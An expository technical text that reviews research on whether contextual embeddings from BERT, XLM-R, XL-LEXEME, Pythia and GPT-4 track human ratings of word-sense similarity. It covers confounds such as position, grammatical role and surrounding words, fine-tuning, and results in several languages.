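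Word-form bias can't be the only reason cosines and ratings differ, because BERT also fell short of human agreement on RAW-C, where the form is constant. None of the studies in the table varies form and sense independently. A test could do so with four sentences, in which "plane" and "planes" each appear once as aircraft and once in geometry. People would presumably rate the singular and plural aircraft as nearly identical in meaning. The gap between that rating and the model's cosine would measure how much inflection alone distorts the score.

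## The effect of sentence position, grammatical role and surrounding words

A word's vector also depends on its position, its grammatical role and the words around it, all of which can change while its sense stays the same. Position has little effect if researchers give the model one sentence at a time. Grammatical role and surrounding words are harder to control because they also help determine which sense a word has.

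### Position in the input

Before the first layer, BERT adds two vectors to each token's entry in the embedding table. One depends on the token's position in the input. The other, the segment encoding, marks whether the token belongs to the first or second passage, a distinction BERT needs for its training task of predicting whether one passage follows another. The first layer therefore receives

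$$x = w + p_i + s$$

where $w$ is the table entry, $p_i$ the vector for position $i$ and $s$ the segment encoding. Traces of $p_i$ and $s$ can reach the top layer in the same way as traces of the word's spelling.

*What do you mean, BERT?* (Mickus, Paperno and colleagues, 2019) showed algebraically that BERT's final vector for a token contains a rescaled copy of the segment encoding $s$, which shifts all the tokens of a second sentence in roughly the same direction. The algebra doesn't prove that this shift remains in the final vector, because the layers' other contributions also depend on $s$ and could cancel it.

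To measure the shift, they ran books through the 24-layer BERT, two consecutive sentences at a time. They split each word's final-layer vectors into those from first sentences and those from second sentences, then measured how far the vectors in each group were from their own group's mean and from the other group's mean. On average, the vectors were closer to their own group's mean by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.53).

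However, a group's own mean always fits better. For a group of vectors $E$ with mean $m$, and any other point $r$,

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\lVert x-r\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\lVert x-m\rVert^2 + \lVert m-r\rVert^2$$

and the last term can't be negative. If a word had 10 uses in each position and position had no effect at all, the gap would still be about a fifth of the vectors' spread. With 1,000 uses in each position, it would be 0.2%. Mickus and colleagues did find smaller gaps for frequent words, as chance alone would produce, and they report no comparison with a random split. Their effect size is therefore too large by an unknown amount.

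Their test on sentence pairs is better evidence. They summed the word vectors in each sentence, took the cosine between the two sums and correlated it with human ratings of how related the sentences were. On two collections of ratings, the Spearman correlations were 0.36 and 0.37 when both sentences went into BERT as one input, and 0.48 and 0.59 when each went in separately. The segment encodings may not account for the whole difference, since the word vectors in a shared input also depend on the other sentence. Running each sentence separately solves the problem in either case and takes no extra effort.

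Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position in a sentence from its vector. The classifier was almost perfect on the lowest three layers of BERT and RoBERTa and less accurate on higher layers, though RoBERTa's upper layers kept more of the positional information than BERT's.

They also linked both models' outlier dimensions to the position vectors, and tested whether removing these dimensions helps to separate word senses. They labelled a WiC pair "same meaning" if its cosine was above a threshold. Setting the outliers to zero raised the best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa, which is about 50 more correct pairs out of 5,428 for each model. Some of this gain may be luck, because each figure is the best over all layers and nine thresholds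 on the same data.

A classifier can find information that barely affects distances, so Laicher and colleagues' clusters are a more direct test. They labelled each use by whether the target word was among the first three words of its sentence, among the last three or in between. The adjusted Rand index between these labels and BERT's clusters was at most 0.012 in unchanged text and 0.027 after they replaced words with lemmas. For word form, it was as high as 0.907. The three labels are coarse, and clusters mainly reflect the strongest influences, so position could still shift individual cosines a little.

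Short invented sentences remove most of the remaining variation in the target word's position. In Haber and Poesio's materials, the target word always comes second, after "The". In RAW-C, it usually has the same word position in both sentences of a pair, but BERT numbers positions by token, so "lamb" can have different positions in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" if BERT splits "marinated" into pieces.

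### Subjects and objects

In "The chef chopped the onion", a reader can tell the subject from the object without using word order, because chefs chop things and onions don't. Ordinary sentences therefore can't show whether BERT's vectors encode a noun's grammatical role in a given sentence or only the role it usually has. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, separated the two by swapping subjects and objects, which produced sentences like "The onion chopped the chef" with exactly the same words as the originals.

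For each layer, they trained a small neural network to distinguish subjects from objects, using the vectors of 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns from annotated text. They tested it on the original and swapped sentences. In the higher layers, it classified both versions with high accuracy, so "onion" had a recognisably different vector as a subject than as an object. In the lower layers, its classification depended mainly on the word itself. When a natural sentence used a noun in an unusual role, the network could usually identify the role only from the middle layers upwards.

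The networks might have relied on a rough cue, such as subjects coming earlier in the sentence. To check this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested new networks on shuffled sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. The new networks did little better than chance on nouns in untypical roles, so approximate position isn't enough to identify a noun's role.

These results show that grammatical role affects a word's vector, but they don't show whether it affects the parts that encode meaning. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) tested this in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, using people's ratings of 535 words on 65 features, such as how strongly a word involves the body or the movement of living things. They trained a model to predict the ratings from BERT's vectors and applied it to 486 of the original sentences and their swapped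 versions. Nouns had higher predicted values on features associated with living things when they were subjects than when they were objects, even though the noun and the other words in the sentence were the same.

People show the same tendency. Chronis and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read "The rom mecked the zarg" and rated the invented subject "rom" as more animate. Part of the effect of role may therefore be a real difference in how people understand the word. But raters would presumably say that "bat" has the same meaning in "The bat bit the farmer" and "The farmer caught the bat". None of these studies compared the cosines of such pairs with those of different-sense pairs, a comparison that would show how much role matters.

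Verbs' contextual embeddings also contain information about their subjects. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, generated sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and took the final-layer vectors of "is" and "are". They compared these with three sets of artificial vectors, made by joining the verb's GloVe embedding to that of the subject ("doctors"), the other noun in the sentence ("cars") or a random noun from outside the sentence.

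The comparison uses representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For a sample of 200 sentences, Lepori and McCoy computed the dissimilarity between each pair of verb vectors, first in BERT and then in each artificial set, and took the Spearman correlation between BERT's dissimilarities and those of each set. They repeated this for 100 samples. Because the method compares only dissimilarities, the two kinds of vector can have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated coordinates.

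| Noun in the artificial vector | "The doctors by the cars are ugly" | Sentences with a relative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.524 | 0.667 |
| Other noun in the sentence | 0.478 | 0.651 |
| Random noun | 0.440 | 0.600 |

In sentences like the example, the subject improved the match by 0.084 over a random noun, and the other noun improved it by 0.038, even though that noun is closer to the verb. The subject's advantage was smaller in sentences with a relative clause. "Are" means the same whether the doctors or the cars are ugly, so these differences would be noise in a test of word senses. But Lepori and McCoy tested only "is" and "are", and verbs with more content may depend less on their subjects.

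The subject of a verb with several senses also helps show which sense is meant. Lepori and McCoy give the example of "The bull charged the man" and "The prosecutor charged the man". A vector for "charged" that ignored the subject couldn't separate these two senses.

### Grammar in the noun-verb test

In the noun-verb test by Li and colleagues, grammar can change the ranking of words only if it affects some words' cosines more than others. The next table illustrates this with real human scores for three words from the test and invented cosines.

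| Word | Human score | Cosine from meaning alone | With a constant grammatical effect | With an uneven grammatical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aim | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| force | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| cross | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Lowering every cosine by 0.10 leaves the correlation at 1. If grammar instead lowers the cosine of "aim" by 0.20 and the others by 0.05, "force" ranks above "aim" and the correlation falls to 0.5.

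The effect of grammatical role has to be constant in the cosine, and adding the same vector to every verb does not guarantee this. Suppose that being a verb always adds (0, 1), and that two words each have the same meaning as noun and verb. If their noun vectors are (3, 0) and (1, 0), their verb vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the cosines between noun and verb are 0.95 and 0.71. The second word appears to change its meaning much more, only because its noun vector is shorter.

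The results on subjects and objects suggest that the added vector also differs between words. A verb's mean vector probably reflects its typical subjects, which vary from verb to verb, and a noun's mean vector depends on how often the noun is a subject. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for the 138 words, so it is unknown how much they contribute to the gap between the models and the human scores.

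### Words that share a sentence

Context can also make the embeddings of words with different meanings similar. Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, tested this with homonyms in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Galician. For each sense, a linguist wrote sentences that differ only in the target word, such as "We're going to the airport by coach", "by bus" and "by bicycle", and two more sentences that use "coach" and "bus" in other contexts. When other native speakers labelled a sample, their chance-corrected agreement with the original labels was 0.94. Agreement is usually much lower for polysemous words.

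Each test item consists of three uses, two with the same sense and one with a different sense. A model is right if the cosine between the two same-sense uses is higher than both of the other cosines. If the cosines were in random order, this would happen a third of the time.

When the same word appeared in three different sentences, BERT was right in 98% of the English items and 85% on average across the four languages. Its vectors therefore separate unrelated meanings well if the contexts differ. In another test, two synonyms competed with a word of a different meaning that shared a sentence with at least one of them. One item contains these sentences:

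- He was watching a football match.
- A game consists of two halves lasting 45 minutes.
- He was watching a football stadium.

BERT's vector for "match" should have been closest to "game", but it was not. Across the four languages, BERT was right on only 42% of such items, compared with 64% for fastText, whose static embeddings can't be skewed by the sentence because they don't depend on it.

Model size may also matter. In English, BERT-base got 44% of these items right, while BERT-large got 57%, the same as fastText. The difference between the two BERT models is uncertain because there were only 68 English items, so it amounts to about nine items.

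This test compares different words in the same sentence, whereas a rating study compares one word in two sentences. Uses of a word with the same sense tend to occur in similar texts, so in a rating study with natural sentences, a model could match the ratings fairly well by measuring how similar the two contexts are. It would then misjudge pairs where different senses appear in similar sentences, or where the same sense appears in very different sentences.

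The influence of a context word can also depend on its position. *Start Making Sense(s)* examined attention in Pythia, a family of models that see only the preceding words. Attention is the set of weights a model uses to mix information from other words into a word's vector. In the test sentences, the informative word came directly before the target, as in "gaseous atmosphere". It was then moved further away ("gaseous kind of atmosphere") or replaced with a verb. In the smallest model, the components that link the target to the informative word were highly sensitive to these changes, but some in a larger model were much more robust.

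### Context or sense

In 2020, Haber and Poesio suggested that BERT's vectors might encode context better than word meaning. They argued that a model of context can more easily judge whether two contexts fit together than whether a word means the same in both. Their 2021 results undermined this suggestion, but Garcia used different evidence to reach a conclusion similar to the 2020 one, that the upper layers may take in too much context at the expense of the word itself.

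"Bat" is spelled the same whether it means the animal or the club, so a vector must encode some context to encode the word's sense. The disagreement is about how much else the vector encodes. If it encoded only the sense, it wouldn't change when the context changed but the sense stayed the same. The work on subjects and verbs shows that BERT's vectors do change in such cases.

If the target word's vector only summarised its sentence, a vector for the whole sentence should predict human judgements about as well. In Haber and Poesio's 2020 data, the correlation with acceptability was 0.48 for BERT's vector for the target word and 0.01 for its pooled vector for the whole sentence. This is weak evidence, because pooled vectors are not designed for comparison by cosine. Garcia's results are more mixed. In items that compared a word with a synonym and with its own homonym, an average over all the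 words in the sentence did better than the target word's vector in three of the four languages.

In RAW-C, same-sense pairs such as "fruit bat" and "furry bat" share as many words as different-sense pairs, yet BERT's distances were about 0.10 smaller for the same-sense pairs. The amount of shared context can't explain this difference. But the modifiers in same-sense pairs may be closer in meaning to each other, and the distances could be smaller simply because the target word's vector contains information about its neighbours. Comparing distances between the modifiers' static embeddings with the human ratings would show how well the modifiers alone predict the ratings.

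People and models also use the target word differently. *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets* compared the two by masking the target word and measuring how much of the full performance remained:

$$\text{context bias} = \frac{M_C - M_L}{M_F - M_L}$$

$M_C$ is the accuracy with the context alone, $M_F$ the accuracy with the full input, and $M_L$ the accuracy when the whole input is masked and the model can use only the label proportions. If these were 65%, 70% and 50%, the bias would be 0.75, meaning that the context alone gives three quarters of the gain over $M_L$ that the full input gives. On WiC, BERT's bias was close to 1, while people needed both the word and its context to do well.

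One WiC pair contains "a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "the breed of tulip", labelled as different in meaning. With "breed" masked, people guessed "type" and judged the meanings to be the same, which is reasonable for "type". BERT answered "different" whether or not "breed" was masked. Because the models in this study had additional training on each task, the result shows what BERT can learn from WiC, not what the cosines between its original embeddings measure.

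### What each control costs

Researchers have four main ways to reduce these effects:

| Control | Studies that use it | What it controls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target word always the subject | Haber and Poesio | Role and position | Covers only nouns, in one role |
| Matched sentence frames | Trott and Bergen | Role, position and most of the context | A single word has to indicate the sense |
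| One part of speech | Nair and colleagues, Trott and Bergen, Garcia | Differences between nouns and verbs | Excludes noun-verb pairs |
| Averaging over many sentences | Li and colleagues, Nair and colleagues | Chance differences between sentences | Needs labelled text and hides single uses |

If BERT represents subjects as more animate, always making the target word the subject may favour some senses over others. A newspaper as an organisation acts like a person, for example when it fires its editor, whereas a physical newspaper is more typically the object of verbs such as "read" or "fold". Keeping the target word as the subject removes variation in grammatical role between sentences, but it may still shift the embeddings of both senses towards the organisation sense. It also doesn't control for surrounding words, because the predicates differ completely from one sentence to the next.

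Matched frames are the strictest of the four, but a single modifier gives a model little context. They also limit the choice of senses, because both senses have to fit the same sentence.

Keeping to one part of speech is easy, but it can shrink a dataset considerably, and it leaves differences between subjects and objects in place. It cut Garcia's four English tests from 378 items to 269. Garcia's report that BERT's accuracy was 0.24 higher on average when items that mix parts of speech were included can't be right, because there were too few of these items to raise accuracy by even 0.1 in any of the languages. A gain of 0.24 would have been strong evidence that part of speech makes meanings easier to separate.

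Averaging reduces random differences between sentences. With $n$ independent uses, the variance that these differences add to a mean vector is $1/n$ of its value for a single use, so the minimum of 80 uses per class in Li and colleagues' data removes nearly all of it. Averaging doesn't remove systematic differences, however many sentences there are. If "newspaper" is a grammatical subject in 80% of its uses as an organisation and 20% of its uses as a physical object, the two mean vectors will differ by 60% of the full shift between subject and grammatical object. Surrounding words also differ systematically, because the two senses appear in different kinds of text.

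A mean vector describes a sense in general, so researchers can't compare it with ratings of two particular sentences. They can instead keep natural sentences and use regression to estimate the effects of role, position and context, as Zhou and colleagues did for spelling and frequency. To measure how similar two contexts are, they could mask the target word in each sentence and take the cosine between the model's vectors for the masked words. If the cosine between the target words' own vectors still helped to predict the ratings in a regression that included this measure, it would have to reflect more than the similarity of the contexts. The masked vectors would also contain some information about the sense, because context reveals it, so this method would tend to underestimate how well the model represents meaning.

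## Other languages, fine-tuned XLM-R and generative language models

Most of the comparisons described so far used English words and models from 2020 or earlier. Researchers have since repeated them in other languages, trained XLM-R to tell senses apart, and tested generative models, which produce text from left to right. Ordinary BERT models perform about as well in Spanish as in English. Several newer models match human ratings much better, but some only after training on labelled senses.

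### Ratings of Spanish nouns

Rivière and colleagues modelled their Spanish sentence pairs on RAW-C and named the set SAW-C. They recruited 139 paid participants through the website Prolific and kept the answers of 131, nearly all from Mexico, Spain and Chile. Participants rated how related two uses of a noun were, from 1 ("totally unrelated") to 5 ("same meaning"). Same-sense pairs averaged 4.35 and different-sense pairs 2.11. The average ratings from the three countries correlated with one another at more than 0.82, so regional differences in vocabulary had little effect.

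The main model was BETO, a 12-layer BERT trained on about three billion words of Spanish. Its results are very similar to the English ones:

| | English (RAW-C) | Spanish (SAW-C) |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of distances with ratings | −0.58 (BERT) | −0.61 (BETO) |
| Human agreement, one against the rest | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance explained by distances | 37% (BERT and ELMo) | 36% (BETO) |
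| Variance explained by sense labels | 66% | 61% |
| Variance explained by both | 71% | 66% |

The Spanish labels only distinguish same-sense from different-sense pairs, while the English ones also separate homonymy from polysemy. In both languages, the distances add 5 percentage points to what the labels explain.

BETO's final layer matched the ratings best, but it explained only one percentage point more variance than layer 7. This resembles the plateau in the 138-word test. Layer 6 was best at separating same-sense from different-sense pairs. Across 12 models, how performance changed across layers depended on the model family. BERT and RoBERTa models improved and then levelled off, while ALBERT models, compact relatives of BERT, declined in their last layers. Their English counterparts showed a weaker version of this pattern on RAW-C.

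The largest Spanish RoBERTa, with about 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), matched the ratings best, though no model reached the level of human agreement. Model size predicted success only when each sentence ended with a full stop. Participants had seen the sentences without one, and the RoBERTa models were especially sensitive to whether the full stop was there.

### Untuned XLM-R and single-language models

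The 12 models included multilingual BERT and XLM-R, both without extra training. They did only about as well as Spanish models with far fewer parameters, possibly because they split more of the target nouns, and split words have less reliable cosines. They averaged 1.3 pieces per noun, against at most 1.07 for the Spanish models.

Periti and Tahmasebi tested the same kinds of model on ratings from word usage graphs in seven languages. The table gives Spearman correlations between ratings of single pairs of uses and cosine similarities from the final layer. The last row gives results for a version of XLM-R with extra training on word senses.

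| Model | English | German | Swedish | Spanish | Chinese | Average, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language BERT | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| XLM-R | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| XL-LEXEME | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The average also covers Russian and Norwegian. A BERT trained on one language did better than both multilingual models in every language except Swedish. Hassert and Lareau's *Word sense induction for (French) verb valency discovery* reports a similar result for French, where CamemBERT, a French model, beat the multilingual models XLM-R and T5 at grouping the uses of 66 verbs by sense. That study compared the groups with sense labels instead of ratings.

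XLM-R was also weak in the 138-word test, where multilingual BERT did better. XLM-R was slightly ahead in English and in one of the two Norwegian datasets, although Periti and Tahmasebi write that multilingual BERT consistently outperforms it. The 2020 finding that holds up best is that XLM-R does worse than an English BERT on English.

These figures also matter for the study of 25 languages by Li and colleagues, which relied on multilingual BERT's distances in every language. The correlation between those distances and human ratings was below 0.3 in Russian and 0.41 in Chinese, so the distances probably don't reflect meaning equally well in every language. Averaging over many uses, as Li and colleagues did, would only partly correct this.

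### How XL-LEXEME learns from pairs

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new task. Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues (2023), in *XL-LEXEME*, fine-tuned the 24-layer version of XLM-R on pairs of sentences labelled by whether a target word has the same meaning in both. The pairs come from three multilingual collections modelled on WiC. In one collection, the two sentences are in different languages and contain corresponding words.

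XL-LEXEME puts a marker before and after the target word in each sentence, then runs the two sentences separately through the same network. It combines the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence into one. The markers tell the network which word to concentrate on, so this vector stands for the target word's meaning in that sentence. Training then minimises the contrastive loss

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,y\,\delta^2 + (1-y)\,\max(0,\; m-\delta)^2\right]$$

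where $\delta$ is the cosine distance between the two vectors, $y$ is 1 for a same-sense pair and 0 for a different-sense pair, and $m$ is a margin, set at 0.5. At a distance of 0.3, a same-sense pair has a loss of 0.045, and training pulls the vectors together. A different-sense pair at the same distance has a loss of 0.02, and training pushes them apart. Once a different-sense pair is 0.5 or more apart, its loss is zero and it has no further effect.

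This loss doesn't train the model to place some different senses closer together than others. A homonymous pair and a polysemous pair have the same label, and both stop contributing to the loss beyond the same distance. Even so, the fine-tuned model's average correlation with graded ratings was 0.57, against 0.27 for XLM-R without fine-tuning. The model may retain some gradation from XLM-R, and the labels may also supply some indirectly, because sources are more likely to label distant senses as different.

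The correlations also rose in Swedish, Spanish and Norwegian, which were not in the training pairs. In Swedish the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.63, and Cassotti and colleagues suggest that Swedish benefits from related languages. The method failed on Latin, where XL-LEXEME's estimates of how much words had changed in meaning did not correlate with the human-based ones (−0.06). Latin is rare in XLM-R's training text and absent from the labelled pairs.

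### Predicting the typical rating and the disagreement

*CoMeDi Shared Task* (Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 competition in which systems predicted human ratings of pairs of word uses. The ratings were on the four-point DURel scale and covered Chinese, English, German, Norwegian, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. The first task was to predict the median rating of each pair, and the second was to predict how much the raters disagreed, measured as the average absolute difference between two raters' ratings. If three people rate a pair 2, 3 and 2, the median is 2 and the disagreement is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. No target word appeared in both the training and the test data.

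The organisers scored predictions of the median by their Krippendorff's alpha with the true medians. Predictions had to be whole numbers from 1 to 4, so many systems cut the range of cosines at three thresholds. XLM-R without fine-tuning scored 0.12 this way and XL-LEXEME 0.58. The best of the five teams scored 0.66 with DeepMistake, another fine-tuned XLM-R. DeepMistake reads both sentences together and outputs the probability that the word has the same meaning in both, so it doesn't produce a separate vector for each use.

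The organisers made the first task easier by removing pairs on which raters differed by more than one point. The second task, predicting how much raters disagreed, kept such pairs, and the best system's predictions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.23 with the disagreement. The best result for any language was 0.54, in Chinese, while no listed system exceeded 0.08 in English. Schlechtweg and colleagues conclude that predicting disagreement remains difficult.

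Part of the difficulty is probably in the data, because a few ratings give a poor estimate of how much people disagree. If everyone is equally likely to rate a pair 2 or 3, two raters will agree half the time, giving a disagreement score of 0, and differ the other half, giving a score of 1. Two equally controversial pairs can therefore get opposite scores, and no system could predict which pair will get which.

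Yadav and Schlechtweg (2025), in *XL-DURel*, tested whether graded ratings are better training data than yes/no labels. They combined the roughly 250,000 labelled pairs used for XL-LEXEME with 48,000 rated pairs from the competition and tried several loss functions. One of them penalises pairs in the wrong order:

$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum \exp\big(\lambda\,(s_{kl} - s_{uv})\big)\Big)$$

The sum covers every case in which people rated pair $uv$ higher than pair $kl$. Here $s$ is the model's similarity and $\lambda$ is 20. If a pair rated 4 has a similarity of 0.6 and a pair rated 2 has 0.7, the loss is 2.13. If the similarities are swapped, it is 0.13. The loss is higher when the model orders pairs differently from people, which is close to what a Spearman correlation measures.

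The best model, XL-DURel, used this loss with similarity based on angles between complex numbers instead of cosine. It scored 0.67 on the median task, compared with 0.66 for DeepMistake and 0.57 for a model trained on the same data with the contrastive loss, which reduces the ratings to yes or no. The lead over DeepMistake means little, since scores varied by 0.01 to 0.03 when Yadav and Schlechtweg repeated some of the training runs. The 0.10 gap between the models trained with the two losses suggests that graded ratings contain information that yes/no labels lose.

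The same cosine can also correspond to different ratings in different languages, even within one fine-tuned model. Under the thresholds for XL-LEXEME, a cosine of 0.60 corresponds to a rating of 2 in English, 3 in Spanish and 4 in Norwegian.

### Pairs of different words

XL-LEXEME was trained only on pairs that compare a word with itself or with its counterpart in another language. *CALE* (Liétard and Loiseau, 2025) adds pairs of different English words. In one example, "distinguish" in a sentence about musical notes and "recognize" in a sentence about shapes count as the same concept because both mean telling things apart. "Recognize" in a sentence about a government and a state's autonomy counts as a different concept. Liétard and Loiseau took 156,000 training pairs from SemCor, using its WordNet labels, and fine-tuned both XLM-R and XL-LEXEME on them with a contrastive loss.

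To test the models, they labelled a pair as the same concept if its cosine distance was below a threshold chosen on other data. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on same-concept and different-concept pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Same word | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, layers 14–17 | 59.1% | 68.4% |
| XLM-R, layers 21–24 | 59.6% | 63.5% |
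| XL-LEXEME | 62.4% | 82.7% |
| CALE, from XLM-R | 65.9% | 86.4% |
| CALE, from XL-LEXEME | 67.2% | 84.4% |

Every model still had trouble telling apart the senses of a single word. Each model had one threshold for both kinds of pair, so a separate threshold for same-word pairs might have given better results. WordNet's fine sense distinctions also make some of the labels doubtful.

CALE reduced the influence of spelling. In XLM-R, two different senses of one word were on average closer (a cosine distance of 0.130) than two different words for the same concept (0.157). After the training, the two senses were farther apart (0.343) than the two words (0.269).

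Liétard and Loiseau tested CALE on CoSimLex, in which people rated how similar two different words were in a passage. This was their closest test to a comparison with graded ratings of one word in two sentences, which they didn't make. In English, the Spearman correlation with the CoSimLex ratings was 0.61 for XLM-R's layers 14–17, 0.63 for XL-LEXEME and 0.67 for CALE. In Croatian, it was 0.53 for XLM-R and 0.68 for CALE, although CALE was trained only on English pairs.

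### Why a gain from training doesn't vindicate the original cosine

XL-LEXEME might do better than XLM-R for several reasons. XLM-R's vector for the target word may already encode the sense, but cosine similarity may not reflect it, for example because of outlier dimensions. Fine-tuning may then only need to shrink the misleading dimensions. The information may instead be in a lower layer or in the vectors of other words, and fine-tuning may move it into the target word's output vector. Or fine-tuning on labelled pairs may add sense distinctions that XLM-R does not represent.

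Fine-tuning adjusts the weights throughout the network, so a higher correlation afterwards can't show which of these happened. It does show that a network that starts from XLM-R can learn to arrange uses by sense. The correlation of 0.27 measures how well the cosines from XLM-R's final layer did this before fine-tuning.

The improvement in Swedish is evidence that XLM-R already contained much of the information. The fine-tuning used no Swedish sentences, so it can't have taught the model the senses of Swedish words and must have built on what XLM-R had learned from ordinary Swedish text.

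The size of the gain also depends on which version and layers of XLM-R are used for comparison. Periti and Tahmasebi appear to have used the 12-layer version, whereas XL-LEXEME was fine-tuned from the 24-layer version. Liétard and Loiseau used the 24-layer version throughout and also tried its middle layers. There, XL-LEXEME led by only 3 percentage points on same-word pairs and 0.02 on the English CoSimLex ratings, but its lead in detecting changes in meaning in English was still large (0.79 against 0.57).

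Freezing XLM-R and training only a weight for each coordinate of its output would more clearly separate information already hidden in the model from information learned in training. Nair and colleagues ran this kind of test when they trained classifiers on BERT's vectors.

### Why "The newspaper" always gets the same vector

GPT-2, Llama and most other generative models are decoder-only transformers, in which each word's vector can draw only on that word and the words before it. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ in layer $\ell$, then

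$$h_i^{(\ell)} = f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

The restriction comes from training. The model learns to predict each next word, which would be trivial if it could see that word.

"The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain" begin with the same two words, so the input vectors for those words are the same, and the formula gives each word the same vector in both sentences at every layer. The cosine between the two uses of "newspaper" is therefore exactly 1, whatever the senses, which is why Haber and Poesio dropped GPT-2. The model could still encode which sense was meant, but that information would be in the vectors of later words such as "fired" and "wet".

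The simplest solution is to put the informative word first, as in "furry bat". RAW-C does this for nouns but not for verbs. This is harder in Spanish, where the modifier usually follows the noun. Rivière and colleagues tested only models that read in both directions.

A second way is to let the model use the words on both sides of the target word, as in the versions of Llama that Feng and colleagues tested. But this takes extra training, which changes the model, so the cosines no longer describe the original one. A third way is to give the model the sentence twice and take the vector from the second copy, where the target word comes after a full copy of the sentence. This leaves the model unchanged, but the text is unnatural and the repetition itself may affect the vector.

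### Pythia on RAW-C

*Start Making Sense(s)* applied the first method to Pythia, a family of English models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It used only the 504 noun pairs from RAW-C and measured how much of the variance in people's ratings each layer's cosine distances explained.

| Model | Variance explained, best layer |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 15% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 52% |
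| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 60% |
| Human agreement | 64% |

The largest Pythia model did slightly worse than the one with 6.9 billion parameters. BERT and ELMo together explained 37% of the variance on all 672 RAW-C pairs, though those pairs included verbs. Unlike XL-LEXEME, Pythia was not trained on labelled senses, so its results are evidence about cosines between a language model's original vectors.

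However, 60% doesn't prove that Pythia captures fine differences in meaning, because the two dictionary labels alone explained 66% on the full set. The informative word also comes directly before the noun in every sentence, which makes the task easier than in ordinary text.

The best layer was layer 3 of 6 in the smallest Pythia and the last of 24 in the model with 410 million parameters. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a different result for Llama-2, where information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32. The study it cites used WiC and corrected the cosines for anisotropy. Pythia's results don't fit the expectation that generative models peak early because their last layers prepare the prediction of the next word. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, since the studies differ in the model, the sentences and the correction.

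Pythia's developers also released copies of each model saved during training, so researchers can see when the match with human ratings appears. The match improved sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000, after the models had been trained on 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The smallest model was close to its final result by step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, while larger ones kept improving well beyond that. In two of the models, *Start Making Sense(s)* identified components that pass information from the modifier to the noun. Disabling them weakened the match between the distances and the ratings, particularly in the smallest model.

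### Asking a model for a rating

Researchers can also give a generative model the two sentences and ask it to rate how similar the word's meanings are. This avoids the preceding-context problem because the model reads both sentences before it answers. But the answer can draw on information from any layer and on the model's training to follow instructions. A model could rate pairs well even if cosine distance didn't reflect differences in meaning in any of its layers, so a good result can't validate the use of distances.

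Rivière and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the same Spanish instructions as their participants and limited it to a short numerical answer. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the human averages, compared with 0.77 for the average participant and 0.61 for BETO. GPT-4 Turbo can't have memorised the ratings, because Rivière and colleagues had not yet published them. Memorisation is harder to rule out for the same test in English, because RAW-C's ratings have been public since 2021.

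A perfect model would score higher still, as on RAW-C. GPT-4 Turbo dates from November 2023, and later models would probably do better.

On the English word usage graphs, Periti and Tahmasebi got a correlation of 0.61 from GPT-4, 0.63 from XL-LEXEME and 0.50 from BERT. They conclude that XL-LEXEME is the better choice because it is free and much smaller. They also describe both results as close to human agreement, but the human figure, 0.63, is a Krippendorff's alpha, not a correlation. The average Spearman correlation between two raters was 0.69 in the original release of the data and 0.55 in a later one. A single rater's correlation with the average of two others should therefore be roughly 0.63 to 0.75, so GPT-4 and XL-LEXEME are at or slightly below the level of one rater.

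GPT-4 Turbo made errors similar to BETO's on the Spanish pairs, rating same-sense pairs too low and different-sense pairs too high. When Rivière and colleagues held its rating constant in a regression, people still rated same-sense pairs 1.12 points higher than different-sense pairs, half the original gap of 2.24. They take this as a sign that the model is less sensitive to sense boundaries than people are. But as with BERT and ELMo on RAW-C, any imperfect predictor would leave errors in this direction.
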